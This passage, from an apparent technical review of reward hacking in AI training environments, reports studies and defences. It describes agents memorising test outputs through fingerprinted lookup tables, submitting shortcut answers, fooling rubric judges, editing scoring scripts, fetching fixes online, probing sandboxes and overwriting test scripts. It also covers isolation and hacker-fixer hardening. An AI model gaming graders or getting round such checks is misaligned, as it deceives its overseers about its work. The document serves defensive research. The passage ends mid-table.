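J applies only to yes-or-no answers. For numerical tasks, Zarov and colleagues set zero at the score a trivial answer earns, much as the shop's profit score starts from the default policy. They also added automatic tests that submit an empty output, a constant answer, "always pass" and "always fail", and require each to score approximately zero. A generator can run these tests on thousands of environments with very little compute. However, the tests catch only the trivial policies that someone has thought to include, and a less obvious one, such as submitting a molecule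 as its own ingredient, could be missed.

### Test cases that an agent can memorise

A guesser that submits repeatedly to the same test can keep the guesses that raised its score and change the rest. It ends up with a table of right answers but no method for finding them. An agent with a tool for calculating the answers can build the table much faster.

This happened in an Avalon-M1 task that asked the agent to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. The designers deliberately put the test programs in the sandbox, along with gcc, a standard C compiler, because the agent's compiler needed parts of gcc for its last steps. They had foreseen that an agent might store the expected outputs, so the environment also graded each submission on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing.

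One agent got round this by running gcc on all the test programs and storing the outputs in a table. To recognise a program again, it removed the comments and spacing, replaced every name with the same placeholder and calculated a short fingerprint of what was left. Renaming a variable doesn't change that fingerprint. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

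Zarov and colleagues then altered the code itself without changing its meaning, for example by writing a number in another notation or adding redundant brackets and empty statements. The table now failed to match 98.6% of the programs. It still matched about 7 of the 518, and an agent could write a better fingerprint that ignores brackets too. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for each submission to be the complete fix.

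To test a compiler with fresh generation, a program writes random but valid C code, a trusted compiler outside the agent's reach produces the right output, and the grader compares it with the output from the agent's compiler. The method needs such a trusted source of answers. In the shop, the generator samples new customers each month and the solver recalculates the best profit, so an agent would gain nothing from having memorised demand for day 9.

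Fresh test cases need to vary in ways that expose incorrect programs. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs were not varied enough. They give the example of ReLU, a function that returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns 0 passes.

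Changing the cases also adds noise, since one rollout may get easier cases than another. Using the same new cases for every rollout in a comparison group keeps the comparison fair, as long as answers can't leak between rollouts.

*SpecBench* (2026) describes an agent that also memorised answers, replacing a C compiler with a 2,900-line table of stored gcc outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, which it could not see. But a gap of this kind doesn't prove cheating. Another system in the same benchmark passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones because its features worked separately but failed in combination. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise does not count a solution as a hack merely because it passes visible tests and fails hidden ones. The distinction matters less to a reward designer, since neither a hack nor a genuine but faulty solution deserves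 full marks.

Memorising the visible test cases helps a model very little when its solutions are graded on hidden ones. *X-Coder* (2026) reviews 700 solutions to programming-contest problems, written by a model the researchers had trained. Sixty contained stored sample answers or a constant guess, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. The other one passed because it also contained a correct algorithm.

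### Checks that accept a list in place of a rule

Sometimes the task is to find a rule, and the verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right answers for the examples in the question. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The task is to find a rule that explains the difference. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The answer "train 0 goes east" is true but useless, because it doesn't explain why the trains go in different directions.

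Extensional verification tests the answer on the original trains. The rule about red cars and the answer "train 0 goes east" both pass, since both pick out train 0. Isomorphic verification first gives every train and car a new name but leaves the colours and other properties alone. Train 0 becomes train t1, still with a red car and still eastbound. The rule about red cars still works, but "train 0 goes east" fails because no train is called train 0 any more. Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes the extensional test and fails the isomorphic one.

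The researchers gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 16 models or model settings. Some of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning against automatic verifiers, although the researchers had to presume this for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles genuinely solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
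| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without such training | 0 | 0–14% |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the hardest 250 puzzles. A leaderboard using only the extensional test would have credited it with solving about 77% of them and ranked it far above GPT-5. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", and the renaming exposes those too.

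Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained against verifiers. The table fits that conclusion, but two of the OLMo models were trained this way and took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the shortcuts. The models also differ in many other ways.

A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, with rewards up to 10. One copy got its reward from the extensional test and the other from the isomorphic test. In the extensional run, the scores on the two tests rose together until about step 250. Then the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the verifier, but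 the experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it does not establish how often this happens elsewhere.

Renaming is easy because it needs no new answers, and it suits any task where names shouldn't matter. In the shop, renaming the products should not change the profit of a good ordering rule. But renaming has the same limit as the altered C programs. An agent could list the eastbound trains by description ("has a red car, a short car and three wheels, or has...") instead of by name, and that list would still pass after the renaming. It would fail on new trains that follow the same hidden rule, so new cases are the stronger test wherever the generator has the rule.

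### Rubrics and model judges

No set of test cases can settle whether an answer to a medical question is good. For such work, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model decide which criteria the answer meets. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the shop's agent must also write a report for the owner. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the profit, 3 for explaining the largest loss and 2 for recommending next month's first order. A report that does everything except explain the loss earns 7/10 = 0.7.

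Such a reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) designed an experiment to separate these causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs, the reward came from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge. In others, it came from GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

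### When the judge misapplies the rubric

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions this share grew from 39% to 65% over the run, and on science questions from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

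A rising share of mistakes in what the judge newly credits does not by itself prove that the model was learning to fool the judge. The share would also rise if the model ran out of real improvements while the number of mistakes stayed the same. HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

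The judges' mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related but different, or an answer that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made only about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion such as "states the profit and explains the largest loss" into two would probably prevent some of the mistakes in the first group, though the experiment did not test this.

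Checking a judge before training gives little warning of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both. The difference is modest, although the two judges had very different effects. The comparison used ordinary answers, but a policy in training keeps moving towards answers its judge overrates.

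For the same reason, treating a judge's errors as random noise is risky. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies Youden's J to the verifier itself and predicts that training improves accuracy whenever J is above 0, and that more noise only slows the improvement. This is plausible while the error rates stay fixed. But if the policy learns which wrong answers pass, the false-positive rate rises during training and J falls.

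The panel members also scored only 79 to 81 against the human experts, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits in the strong judge's runs, and some of those rejections may therefore be errors. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. They trained only once in each condition.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel members then compared answers from before and after training in the medical run that used the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became 2.8 times as long.

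The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could be wrong or bloated is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention. If an agent adds ten facts to a report, two may meet further criteria, and the rubric doesn't penalise the eight that are irrelevant or false.

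The comparison without a rubric was not entirely neutral, because the judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller majority. The same model also improved on HealthBench, although HealthBench's rubrics also give most of their weight to things an answer should include. A panel of doctors comparing the two sets of answers would be a better guide than either method, but the study did not have one.

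Researchers have proposed changing the training as well as the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), as described in *RubricArmor* (2026), hides a random part of the rubric at every step so that the policy has less chance to fit one list. This may help when a judge is easily fooled on particular criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric never mentioned. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit one and test methods of detecting this.

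### When a judge is still the better choice

A judge is the better choice when the only available test is much narrower than the goal. A program can check whether the shop's report contains the number 900, but an agent can pass that check by writing "900" and nothing else. A judge that is right about most reports rewards the policy for something closer to what the owner wants, at least early in training.

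Sometimes a proper test exists but is too expensive or dangerous to run again. For these cases, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a judge that predicts the test's result from the record of what the agent did. The judge must first learn from real test results.

When code can check only part of a task, the judge can be limited to grading the rest. If the shop's reward is 0.9 times the profit score plus 0.1 times the judge's mark for the report, an agent that completely fools the judge gains 0.1. With the earlier profits of 200 for the default and 1,000 for the best plan, raising profit by about 89 would add the same reward, so the agent has little reason to neglect the shop to improve its report. Zarov and colleagues similarly ran fixed checks before calling a judge in environments where the judge had proved unreliable.

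Zhu and colleagues recommend checking that a judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people before relying on it. The results go out of date as the policy's answers change during training, so developers need to repeat the checks during the run, preferably with a judge from another model family and some comparisons that don't use the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, that likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

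## Keeping the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach

Even an accurate test of the final result fails if the agent can interfere with it. Most graders make a comparison:

reward = grade(what the agent produced, reference)

The reference may be a correct answer, a set of hidden tests or the best possible profit. An agent that can read the reference can copy it without doing the task. An agent that can change the grading code, or the records that the code measures, can get full reward no matter how bad its work is.

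Suppose the simulation of the 30-day shop runs on the same computer as the agent, and a file there lists the demand for every day. An agent that reads the file can follow the solver's plan, make the maximum profit of 1,000 and get a reward of 1, while the best honest policy averages a profit of 760 and gets a reward of 0.7. The alarm for impossible profits does not go off, because 1,000 is possible. If the agent can also edit the sales ledger, it can get the reward without trading.

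*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested defences against these two kinds of access separately. The agents had to improve small machine-learning models in a folder that also contained the test data and the scoring script. A scripted attacker tried both to alter the score and to read the test data during training.

| Defence | Altering the score succeeded | Reading the test data succeeded |
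|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score calculated with a clean outside copy of the script | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same in 120 runs with each of two language models. Because a script carried out the attacks, the table shows which defence stops which attack, not how often an agent would try one. Agents asked only to improve the score tried to edit the scoring script in half of the runs and never read the test data. That figure counts any edit to the script as an attempt, and both models were small, so it is weak evidence about other agents.

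### What the grader can rely on

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantees to hold. The guarantees hold even if an attacker controls everything else. In a training environment, the trusted computing base is whatever must work correctly for the reward to be right, and a designer wants it to be small and out of the agent's reach.

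To find that boundary for Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues started from what their agents could do. Agents in the same organisation shared a command line with administrator rights. It ran in a sandbox that used gVisor, which handles programs' requests to the operating system so that they don't reach the host computer directly. The agents could not set the clock or stop other users' programs, but they could rewrite almost any file, including compilers, system libraries, files awaiting a grade and the program that ran their commands.

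Any check that runs inside such a sandbox uses tools that the agent could have replaced, so the agent could have determined its result. A second check that tests the first doesn't help if it uses the same tools. Zarov and colleagues therefore trusted only components outside the sandbox, namely gVisor's core, the server that runs the environment and assigns rewards, and platform services such as the proxy that handles the sandbox's network traffic.

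Four rules follow from this: references stay outside the sandbox, the environment checks where a program came from when it is built, the server checks from outside whether files have changed, and systems outside the sandbox enforce network limits.

### References stay outside

The reference answers stay on the environment server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when the agent submits its work. Several environments used to leave those tests where agents could find them, but now copy them into a randomly named folder for each submission and delete them afterwards, so the agent can't read them while it works.

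This rule is enough to protect most of the shop. Future demand, the solver's plan and the sales ledger can stay on the server, and the agent needs only tools for placing orders and looking at the shelves. Software tasks are harder to protect because the submission is a program that has to run somewhere during grading.

### Checking provenance at build time

Avalon-M1 checks the provenance of a piece of work, meaning where it came from and how the agent made it. The check is meant to catch delegation, in which an agent passes off existing software as its own. In the first case Zarov and colleagues found, a database server supposedly written in Rust merely started another server written in Python. A jail, an extra layer of confinement for the submitted program, should have prevented this, but it had never worked in that sandbox, and the grader had been running submissions without it and had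 given no warning.

Other agents copied an existing library into their own source code under a new name, or wrote a compiler whose output called the standard compiler. Since tests of the output can't catch this, the environment examines the source and the build before the program runs. For Rust tasks, it

- forbids the language features that could get round the other checks;
- rejects any program that can start another program, and applies the same test to programs that the submission itself produces;
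- accepts only libraries from an approved list;
- builds the program offline with a known compiler, in a sandbox without Python or other interpreters.

A generator that writes tasks in many languages would need a separate set of these checks for each one. OCaml, for instance, has no switch that bans unsafe code, and its build files can contain scripts. Zarov and colleagues wrote a reader for those files that rejects anything it doesn't recognise. The checks listed for Rust don't address source code that an agent copies in by hand, so designers also have to keep such code out of the sandbox.

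### Judging integrity from outside

The build still runs inside the sandbox, where the agent could have replaced the compiler. The environment server therefore records a list of the build tools and the files it will grade at the start of each session, and compares it with a new list before giving credit.

The comparison relies on each file's change time, which the system sets from its own clock. The agent can't set that clock, so the comparison detects a replaced file even if the agent has restored its modification time, which any program can set to any value.

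This does not fully satisfy the rule. The server obtains the list by running ordinary tools inside the sandbox, and an agent could replace them with versions that hide its changes. The list would reveal a crude replacement, since it includes the tools themselves, but it would not reveal a coordinated replacement of several tools. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but report that they have not seen an agent use it and that a search of the tool-call records, which are outside the sandbox, would find the attempt.

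### Enforcing network limits from outside

An agent with administrator rights can undo any network restriction set inside its sandbox. In Avalon-M1, a proxy outside the sandbox checks each request against a list of permitted and forbidden addresses and refuses anything the list doesn't cover. An environment can allow more access while it sets up a task, then switch to a stricter policy before the agent's first command. When the policy changes, the proxy closes every connection opened under the old one.

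Even when the website that hosts a project is blocked, an agent can often get the answer from services that distribute software packages. One public service for the Go language supplies any later version of a project, including the version with the fix the agent is supposed to write. Copies of the project under other names may contain the fix too. The policy has to forbid the task's own project and its known copies before it allows the package service in general. This protection works only if the designer knows about every copy.

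### Designs that Zarov and colleagues rejected

Several simpler designs would protect some of these points but leave others open.

- **Isolation while the program runs, and nothing else.** A jail or a separate grading sandbox limits what a program can do, but the program may already contain a table of answers or a copy of someone else's code.
- **Building and grading on the environment server.** The agent could no longer tamper with the tools, but its code would run beside the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that other sessions share.
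- **Checking the checking tools.** A fingerprint of a tool proves nothing if another tool in the same sandbox calculates it. Uploading a clean checker doesn't help either, because the agent controls the command line that runs it.
- **Refusing to grade if the jail fails.** An agent could then break the jail deliberately and avoid getting a grade. The environment reports the failure and grades the work anyway.

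Zarov and colleagues reject isolation only as a complete defence, so the first item does not conflict with *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). That Berkeley study's checklist for benchmark designers begins by recommending that evaluation code run outside the agent's container. A clean grading sandbox deals with altered tools, and build-time checks deal with borrowed code, so a designer may well want both.

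### Channels through which answers leak

CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting. Much of this information reaches agents through ordinary parts of an environment.

| Channel | What it revealed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback text | SWE-rebench V2, a set of coding tasks, listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission | Report only correctness, scores and counts |
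| Metadata | Data attached to a tool's result entered the agent's context along with the result | Remove it from what the agent sees |
| Error messages | Messages meant to help the agent try again contained parts of the reference | Use messages without reference material |
| Leftover files | A configuration file in one of CAISI's evaluations contained the solution | Remove the solution |
| Version history | The finished code was still stored in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks | Rebuild the project without later versions |
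| Network | Agents found published fixes and walkthroughs | Set network rules for each task |
| Memorised training data | A model may remember how past events turned out | Alter or invent the events |

Many coding tasks give the agent a real project as it was before somebody fixed a bug and ask it to fix the bug. If the copy in the sandbox includes the project's full version history, the stored record of changes to its code, it also contains the fix. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt their projects so that agents could reach nothing later than the task's starting point.

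CAISI's tests gave agents internet access so they could install the software a task needed. OpenAI's o3 used that access to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair, and solved 2 of 498 tasks this way. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, o3 and GPT-5 found published solutions. According to NIST, at least 0.3% of Cybench logs contain a successful cheat. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

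A sandbox cannot stop a model from using answers it already remembers. CAISI treats this separately from answers leaking during the test, which can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. In one Avalon-M1 task, agents bet on past cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% expected from a well-calibrated market. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model remembering results, although better forecasting could also produce such a gap. In an insurance task, they altered the dates and details of past storms so that agents could not recognise the season. The 30-day shop avoids the problem because its customers are invented.

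### When one route closes

OpenSWE is another collection of coding tasks whose version history originally contained the answers. After Zarov and colleagues removed that history, they found in one audit that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the other 42 averaged 0.05.

On these figures, the 24 sessions earned nearly 14 of the roughly 16 points earned across all 66 sessions, or about 87%. A training algorithm that rewards above-average rollouts would mostly have taught the model to look up the answer. In SWE-rebench V2, agents had fetched material from the network in 11 of the 19 sessions that earned a perfect score.

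Zarov and colleagues call this displacement, in which closing one route moves the cheating to another. The published figures don't include how many agents searched GitHub while the history was still available, so some of the 24 might have done so even with the history in place. Tasks with fixes that are easy to find online may also differ from the rest. But the gap between 0.58 and 0.05 is large, and removing the history did not stop agents from getting the answers.

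A more lasting repair than banning a single command is to start from the property the designer needs. Here, the agent must not obtain any version of the project later than its starting point. This requirement covers the project's history, its website, its copies and the package services, including routes that no agent has tried yet.

CAISI found that models' edits to the tests in SWE-bench Verified never worked, because the benchmark restores the original files before grading. But Wang and colleagues showed that the benchmark doesn't remove new files that an agent has added. A nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically could turn every result into a pass. Restoring the original files blocks direct edits to the tests, but the environment must also prevent the agent from influencing the reported result in other ways.

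### The Berkeley audit of agent benchmarks

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported the team's first results in April. An agent built to exploit the benchmarks scored 100% on five of the eight and about 100% on a sixth, without solving a single task. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use. According to Buntz, the team blamed a systemic failure of isolation, not just bugs in scoring code.

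A paper by Wang and colleagues followed in May and covers ten benchmarks. Their auditing program, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to search a benchmark's code for weak points and build an exploit that must work during an ordinary evaluation. The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. BenchJack also listed 219 flaws, but the team demonstrated the exploits only through these scores, which do not confirm every flaw.

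The flaws fall into eight classes. The two that enabled the most exploits are a lack of separation between agent and evaluator and reliance on results that the agent could have produced. FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, had both flaws. The agent and the verifier used the same sandbox one after the other, and the platform read the reward from a file that the agent could write in advance.

AgentBench's grader ran part of the agent's answer as program code, so an answer could change the grader even if the agent ran on a separate machine. Graders should therefore read answers as plain data in a fixed format. A language-model judge has a similar weakness, because an answer can contain instructions that the judge follows. Wang and colleagues recommend clearly marking off the agent's text and checking the judge's scores against fixed rules where possible.

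BenchJack achieved its near-perfect result on Terminal-Bench by reading the verifier's code and looking for a weakness common to all the tasks. In the earlier study by Zhong and colleagues, agents had to attack each task blind and could hack only 15% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The higher figure shows developers how much depends on one shared design choice, while the lower one is closer to what an agent might find without help.

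Repairing the individual flaws often did little. After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the hack rate fell by more than half on only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design, since patching the code can't separate the agent from the grader when they share an environment.

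That explanation fits most of the results, but SWE-bench Pro was among the four that improved even though Wang and colleagues list poor isolation as one of its main flaws. The audit covers only ten benchmarks, which differ in many other ways, so it can't measure how much isolation contributes.

### IQuest-Q1's layers of protection

*IQuest-Q1* (October 2026) describes a language model for command-line work whose developers protect its training environments less strictly. Before a rollout, they clean the version history, remove files that reveal solutions and separate the agent from hidden tests. During the rollout, they restrict network access or inspect tool calls before they run. Afterwards, they use rules and language-model judges to check the record for cheating, and exclude confirmed cases from training.

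ProgramBench, in which an agent recreates an existing program, similarly keeps the reference solution outside the agent's environment. The agent works in a fresh container that has the compiled program and its documentation but not the original source code.

The checks during the rollout are closer to blocking routes one by one, because the developers write the rules from hacks they have already observed. The first agent to find a new route gets past these checks, and the later review has to catch the hack. This approach may be a sensible compromise for a developer with many kinds of environment, since it takes less work than stating and enforcing a property for each task. But *IQuest-Q1* gives no figures for hacking with and without the three layers, so it doesn't show how well they work.

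The version history was a sensible place to start. According to Wang and colleagues, IQuest-Coder-V1, an earlier model with the IQuest name, copied roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from past changes to the code. Without those answers, its claimed score of 81.4% would have been about 61%.

### What protection costs

Strict checks sometimes reject honest work, because an agent that updates a system library for a good reason changes the same files as one that tampers with them. Zarov and colleagues report that their checks blocked some honest builds, so they now repeat a comparison before it blocks anything. They also rerun the checks at every call, so that one false alarm doesn't block the rest of the session. They record warnings from checks on running programs but don't count them in the grade.

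Removing leaks also removes useful information. A programmer usually learns a lot from the name of a failed test, while an agent that receives only a score has to work out what went wrong. Without network access, the agent can't read online documentation or install packages, so it gets no practice at either. Rules that allow individual addresses preserve some of this access, but someone has to write and maintain them.

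These protections also increase running time. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, calculating the score outside the agent's workspace increased the median running time by 25% to 31% when agents were editing code. With an agent that did nothing, the full set of defences added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations that active agents trigger.

The most damaging side effect of security checks for training is that they can wrongly fail a legitimate program and give it a false zero. *IQuest-Q1* therefore sorts failures by cause before training. It counts the model's mistakes as usual, does not count environment faults unrelated to the model's behaviour, and excludes a rollout from training when the grader is at fault.

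Discarding failed rollouts is safe only if the agent can't cause the failures. Otherwise an agent that is doing badly could crash the session and escape a low score. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probing the platform in 25 environments, for example by trying to stop the program that ran their commands, and each of these probes ended the agent's own session. Before discarding a result, the environment server therefore has to establish from outside the sandbox whether the agent caused the crash.

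## Attacking and repairing verifiers before training

Isolation keeps an agent away from the answers and the grading code, but the verifier may still accept bad work. Before training, developers can have a language model attack each verifier, then repair the faults it exposes. With thousands of generated environments, models have to write the repairs too, and a careless repair can make a verifier worse.

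### Balancing two errors

Suppose an attacker in the 30-day shop fills the storeroom on the last evening because the verifier values leftover stock at its selling price. A hasty repair that rejects any month with an order above 50 units would block the trick, but it would also reject an honest agent that places one large order early to save delivery fees. Valuing leftover stock at a realistic clearance price would block the trick without rejecting that agent.

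Wrong acceptances may do more damage than wrong rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) introduced controlled errors into a perfect verifier for access-control decisions, where a program can calculate both the right answer and the reason for it. On this one kind of task, across four verifiers, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with wrong acceptances as with wrong rejections.

Some developers look for both errors during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes model judges that check successful solutions for signs of exploiting a gap in the tests. These judges also check whether hidden tests require something not stated in the task. When every attempt at a task fails, other judges check whether the task is hard or broken.

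Youden's J can measure how well a repair balances the two errors. For a verifier under attack, it is the share of honest attempts that pass minus the share of attacks that pass.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automated the work with three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver.

1. **Precheck.** The solver gets up to four attempts at the original task. If it never passes, the researchers leave the task out, since they could not tell later whether a repair had broken it.
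2. **Attack.** The hacker tries to get full reward without doing the task. It has three tries, and before each new one it can read summaries of its failures. If all three fail, the task counts as robust and the loop stops.
3. **Patch.** The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier or the sandbox's set-up. It can't change the task's instruction. It may also decide that the supposed attack was a legitimate solution, and three such decisions in a row end the loop.
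4. **Validate.** The solver attempts the task honestly with the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and the fixer tries again with the log of the failure.
5. **Repeat.** The hacker attacks the repaired verifier, for up to ten rounds.

The fixer needs the option of calling an attack legitimate because a model told to cheat sometimes solves the task. If the fixer treated that solution as an exploit, it would try to make the verifier reject the right answer. In a November revision of the SWE-bench study, Rajan compared each passing "exploit" with the project's own correct repair. For three of the 14 tasks the study had counted as hackable, the only passing "exploits" were the correct repair, which leaves 11 hackable tasks out of 49. When a newer attacker could not see any of the correct repair, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were still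 that repair.

Zhong and colleagues added two features that help a weak hacker find more exploits. One, verifier access, lets the hacker read the grading code but not edit it. They withdraw this access for the last two of the ten rounds so that the loop ends under conditions closer to those an ordinary agent faces.

In KernelBench, the reward is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the submitted kernel. A hacker that had read the code found the reference program in memory and made it do pointless calculations before every timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862-fold. In 49 attempts on the same task without access to the code, no attacker found this trick.

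The other feature is a shared pool of defences. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same timing code, so a repair that stops an agent from tampering with the clock is useful for every task. Fixers add such repairs to the pool, and the fixers for other tasks import them. The final verifier for the first task combined contributions from 13 other tasks and none from its own run.

### A repaired verifier that rejected honest work

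On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash both attacked and repaired the verifier. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then attacked the repaired verifier without seeing it. In some attacks, the model received one of 15 published exploits as a hint. The researchers ran this final test on one task, square matrix multiplication, because all the tasks share one verifier.

Hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62% of the time before the repairs and 0% afterwards. The success rate of unhinted attacks fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. An attack counted as a success only if the reported speed was at least 12 times that of the reference. An exploit that faked an eightfold speedup would therefore count as a failed attack, although training that rewards speed would still reinforce it.

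These results are for the verifier after an extra round of repair. The loop's own final version also stopped every attack, but it rejected every honest kernel.

To save time, the researchers replaced the solver with the reference solution. The task's instructions show load_inline, the standard function for compiling custom graphics code, as the normal way to submit a kernel, but the reference never uses it. While blocking exploits, the fixer disabled a part of Python that load_inline needs. The reference still passed, so the loop kept the patch.

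At iteration 11, a fixer happened to test one of its own kernels that used load_inline, found that it failed, and narrowed the defence. The share of honest kernels that passed rose to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only to 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, whose kernels also broke when the verifier ran each timed trial in a new thread. The next imports from the shared pool restored the broad defence and the share returned to 0%, which suggests that a pool can spread bad repairs as well as good ones.

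After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer one honest kernel that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed both defences in a single call. The honest pass rate rose to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed.

Relaxing a verifier's defences can also let more attacks through. In the published results for an earlier version of the verifier, from iteration 5, the strict form stopped all the unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the relaxed form let 61% of them through. Anyone who loosens a verifier therefore needs to attack it again.

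### Results on more varied tasks

The 77 Terminal Bench tasks in the same study have much more varied verifiers, and for these tasks the loop did use a language model as its solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted success rate fell from 39% to 17%. Honest passes also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

| Verifier | Unhinted attacks that pass | Honest attempts that pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 76% | 98% | 22 points |
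| KernelBench, end of the loop | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| KernelBench, after relaxation | 0% | 98% | 98 |
| Terminal Bench, original | 39.2% | 76.1% | 36.9 |
| Terminal Bench, repaired | 16.7% | 65.2% | 48.5 |

Some honest attempts fail because the solver makes a mistake, so the changes in the table are more informative than the levels. On Terminal Bench the gap widened, but the repairs also eliminated about one in seven honest passes. In one task, the agent has to debug a logistic regression program. The fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with reference gradients. The test blocks agents that fake the signs of success, but it also rejects honest solutions that add regularisation, a standard technique that changes the gradients.

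The loop was less effective against eight published tricks, whose success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. In the most effective trick, the agent leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear and then overwrites it. This trick still worked in 73% of attempts after the repairs, which had left the agent and the tests in the same sandbox.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore began by moving the grading to a new sandbox and copying in only the files on an expected list. They then ran a longer loop in which the fixer could shorten that list as well as change the tests. Every patch had to pass a review, accept all the stored honest solutions and let a solver without hints complete the task. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made the repairs on 102 Terminal Bench tasks,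 and the attackers included the much stronger Claude Opus 5.

| State of the verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Unhinted attacks | Attacks with published tricks | Attacks after reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
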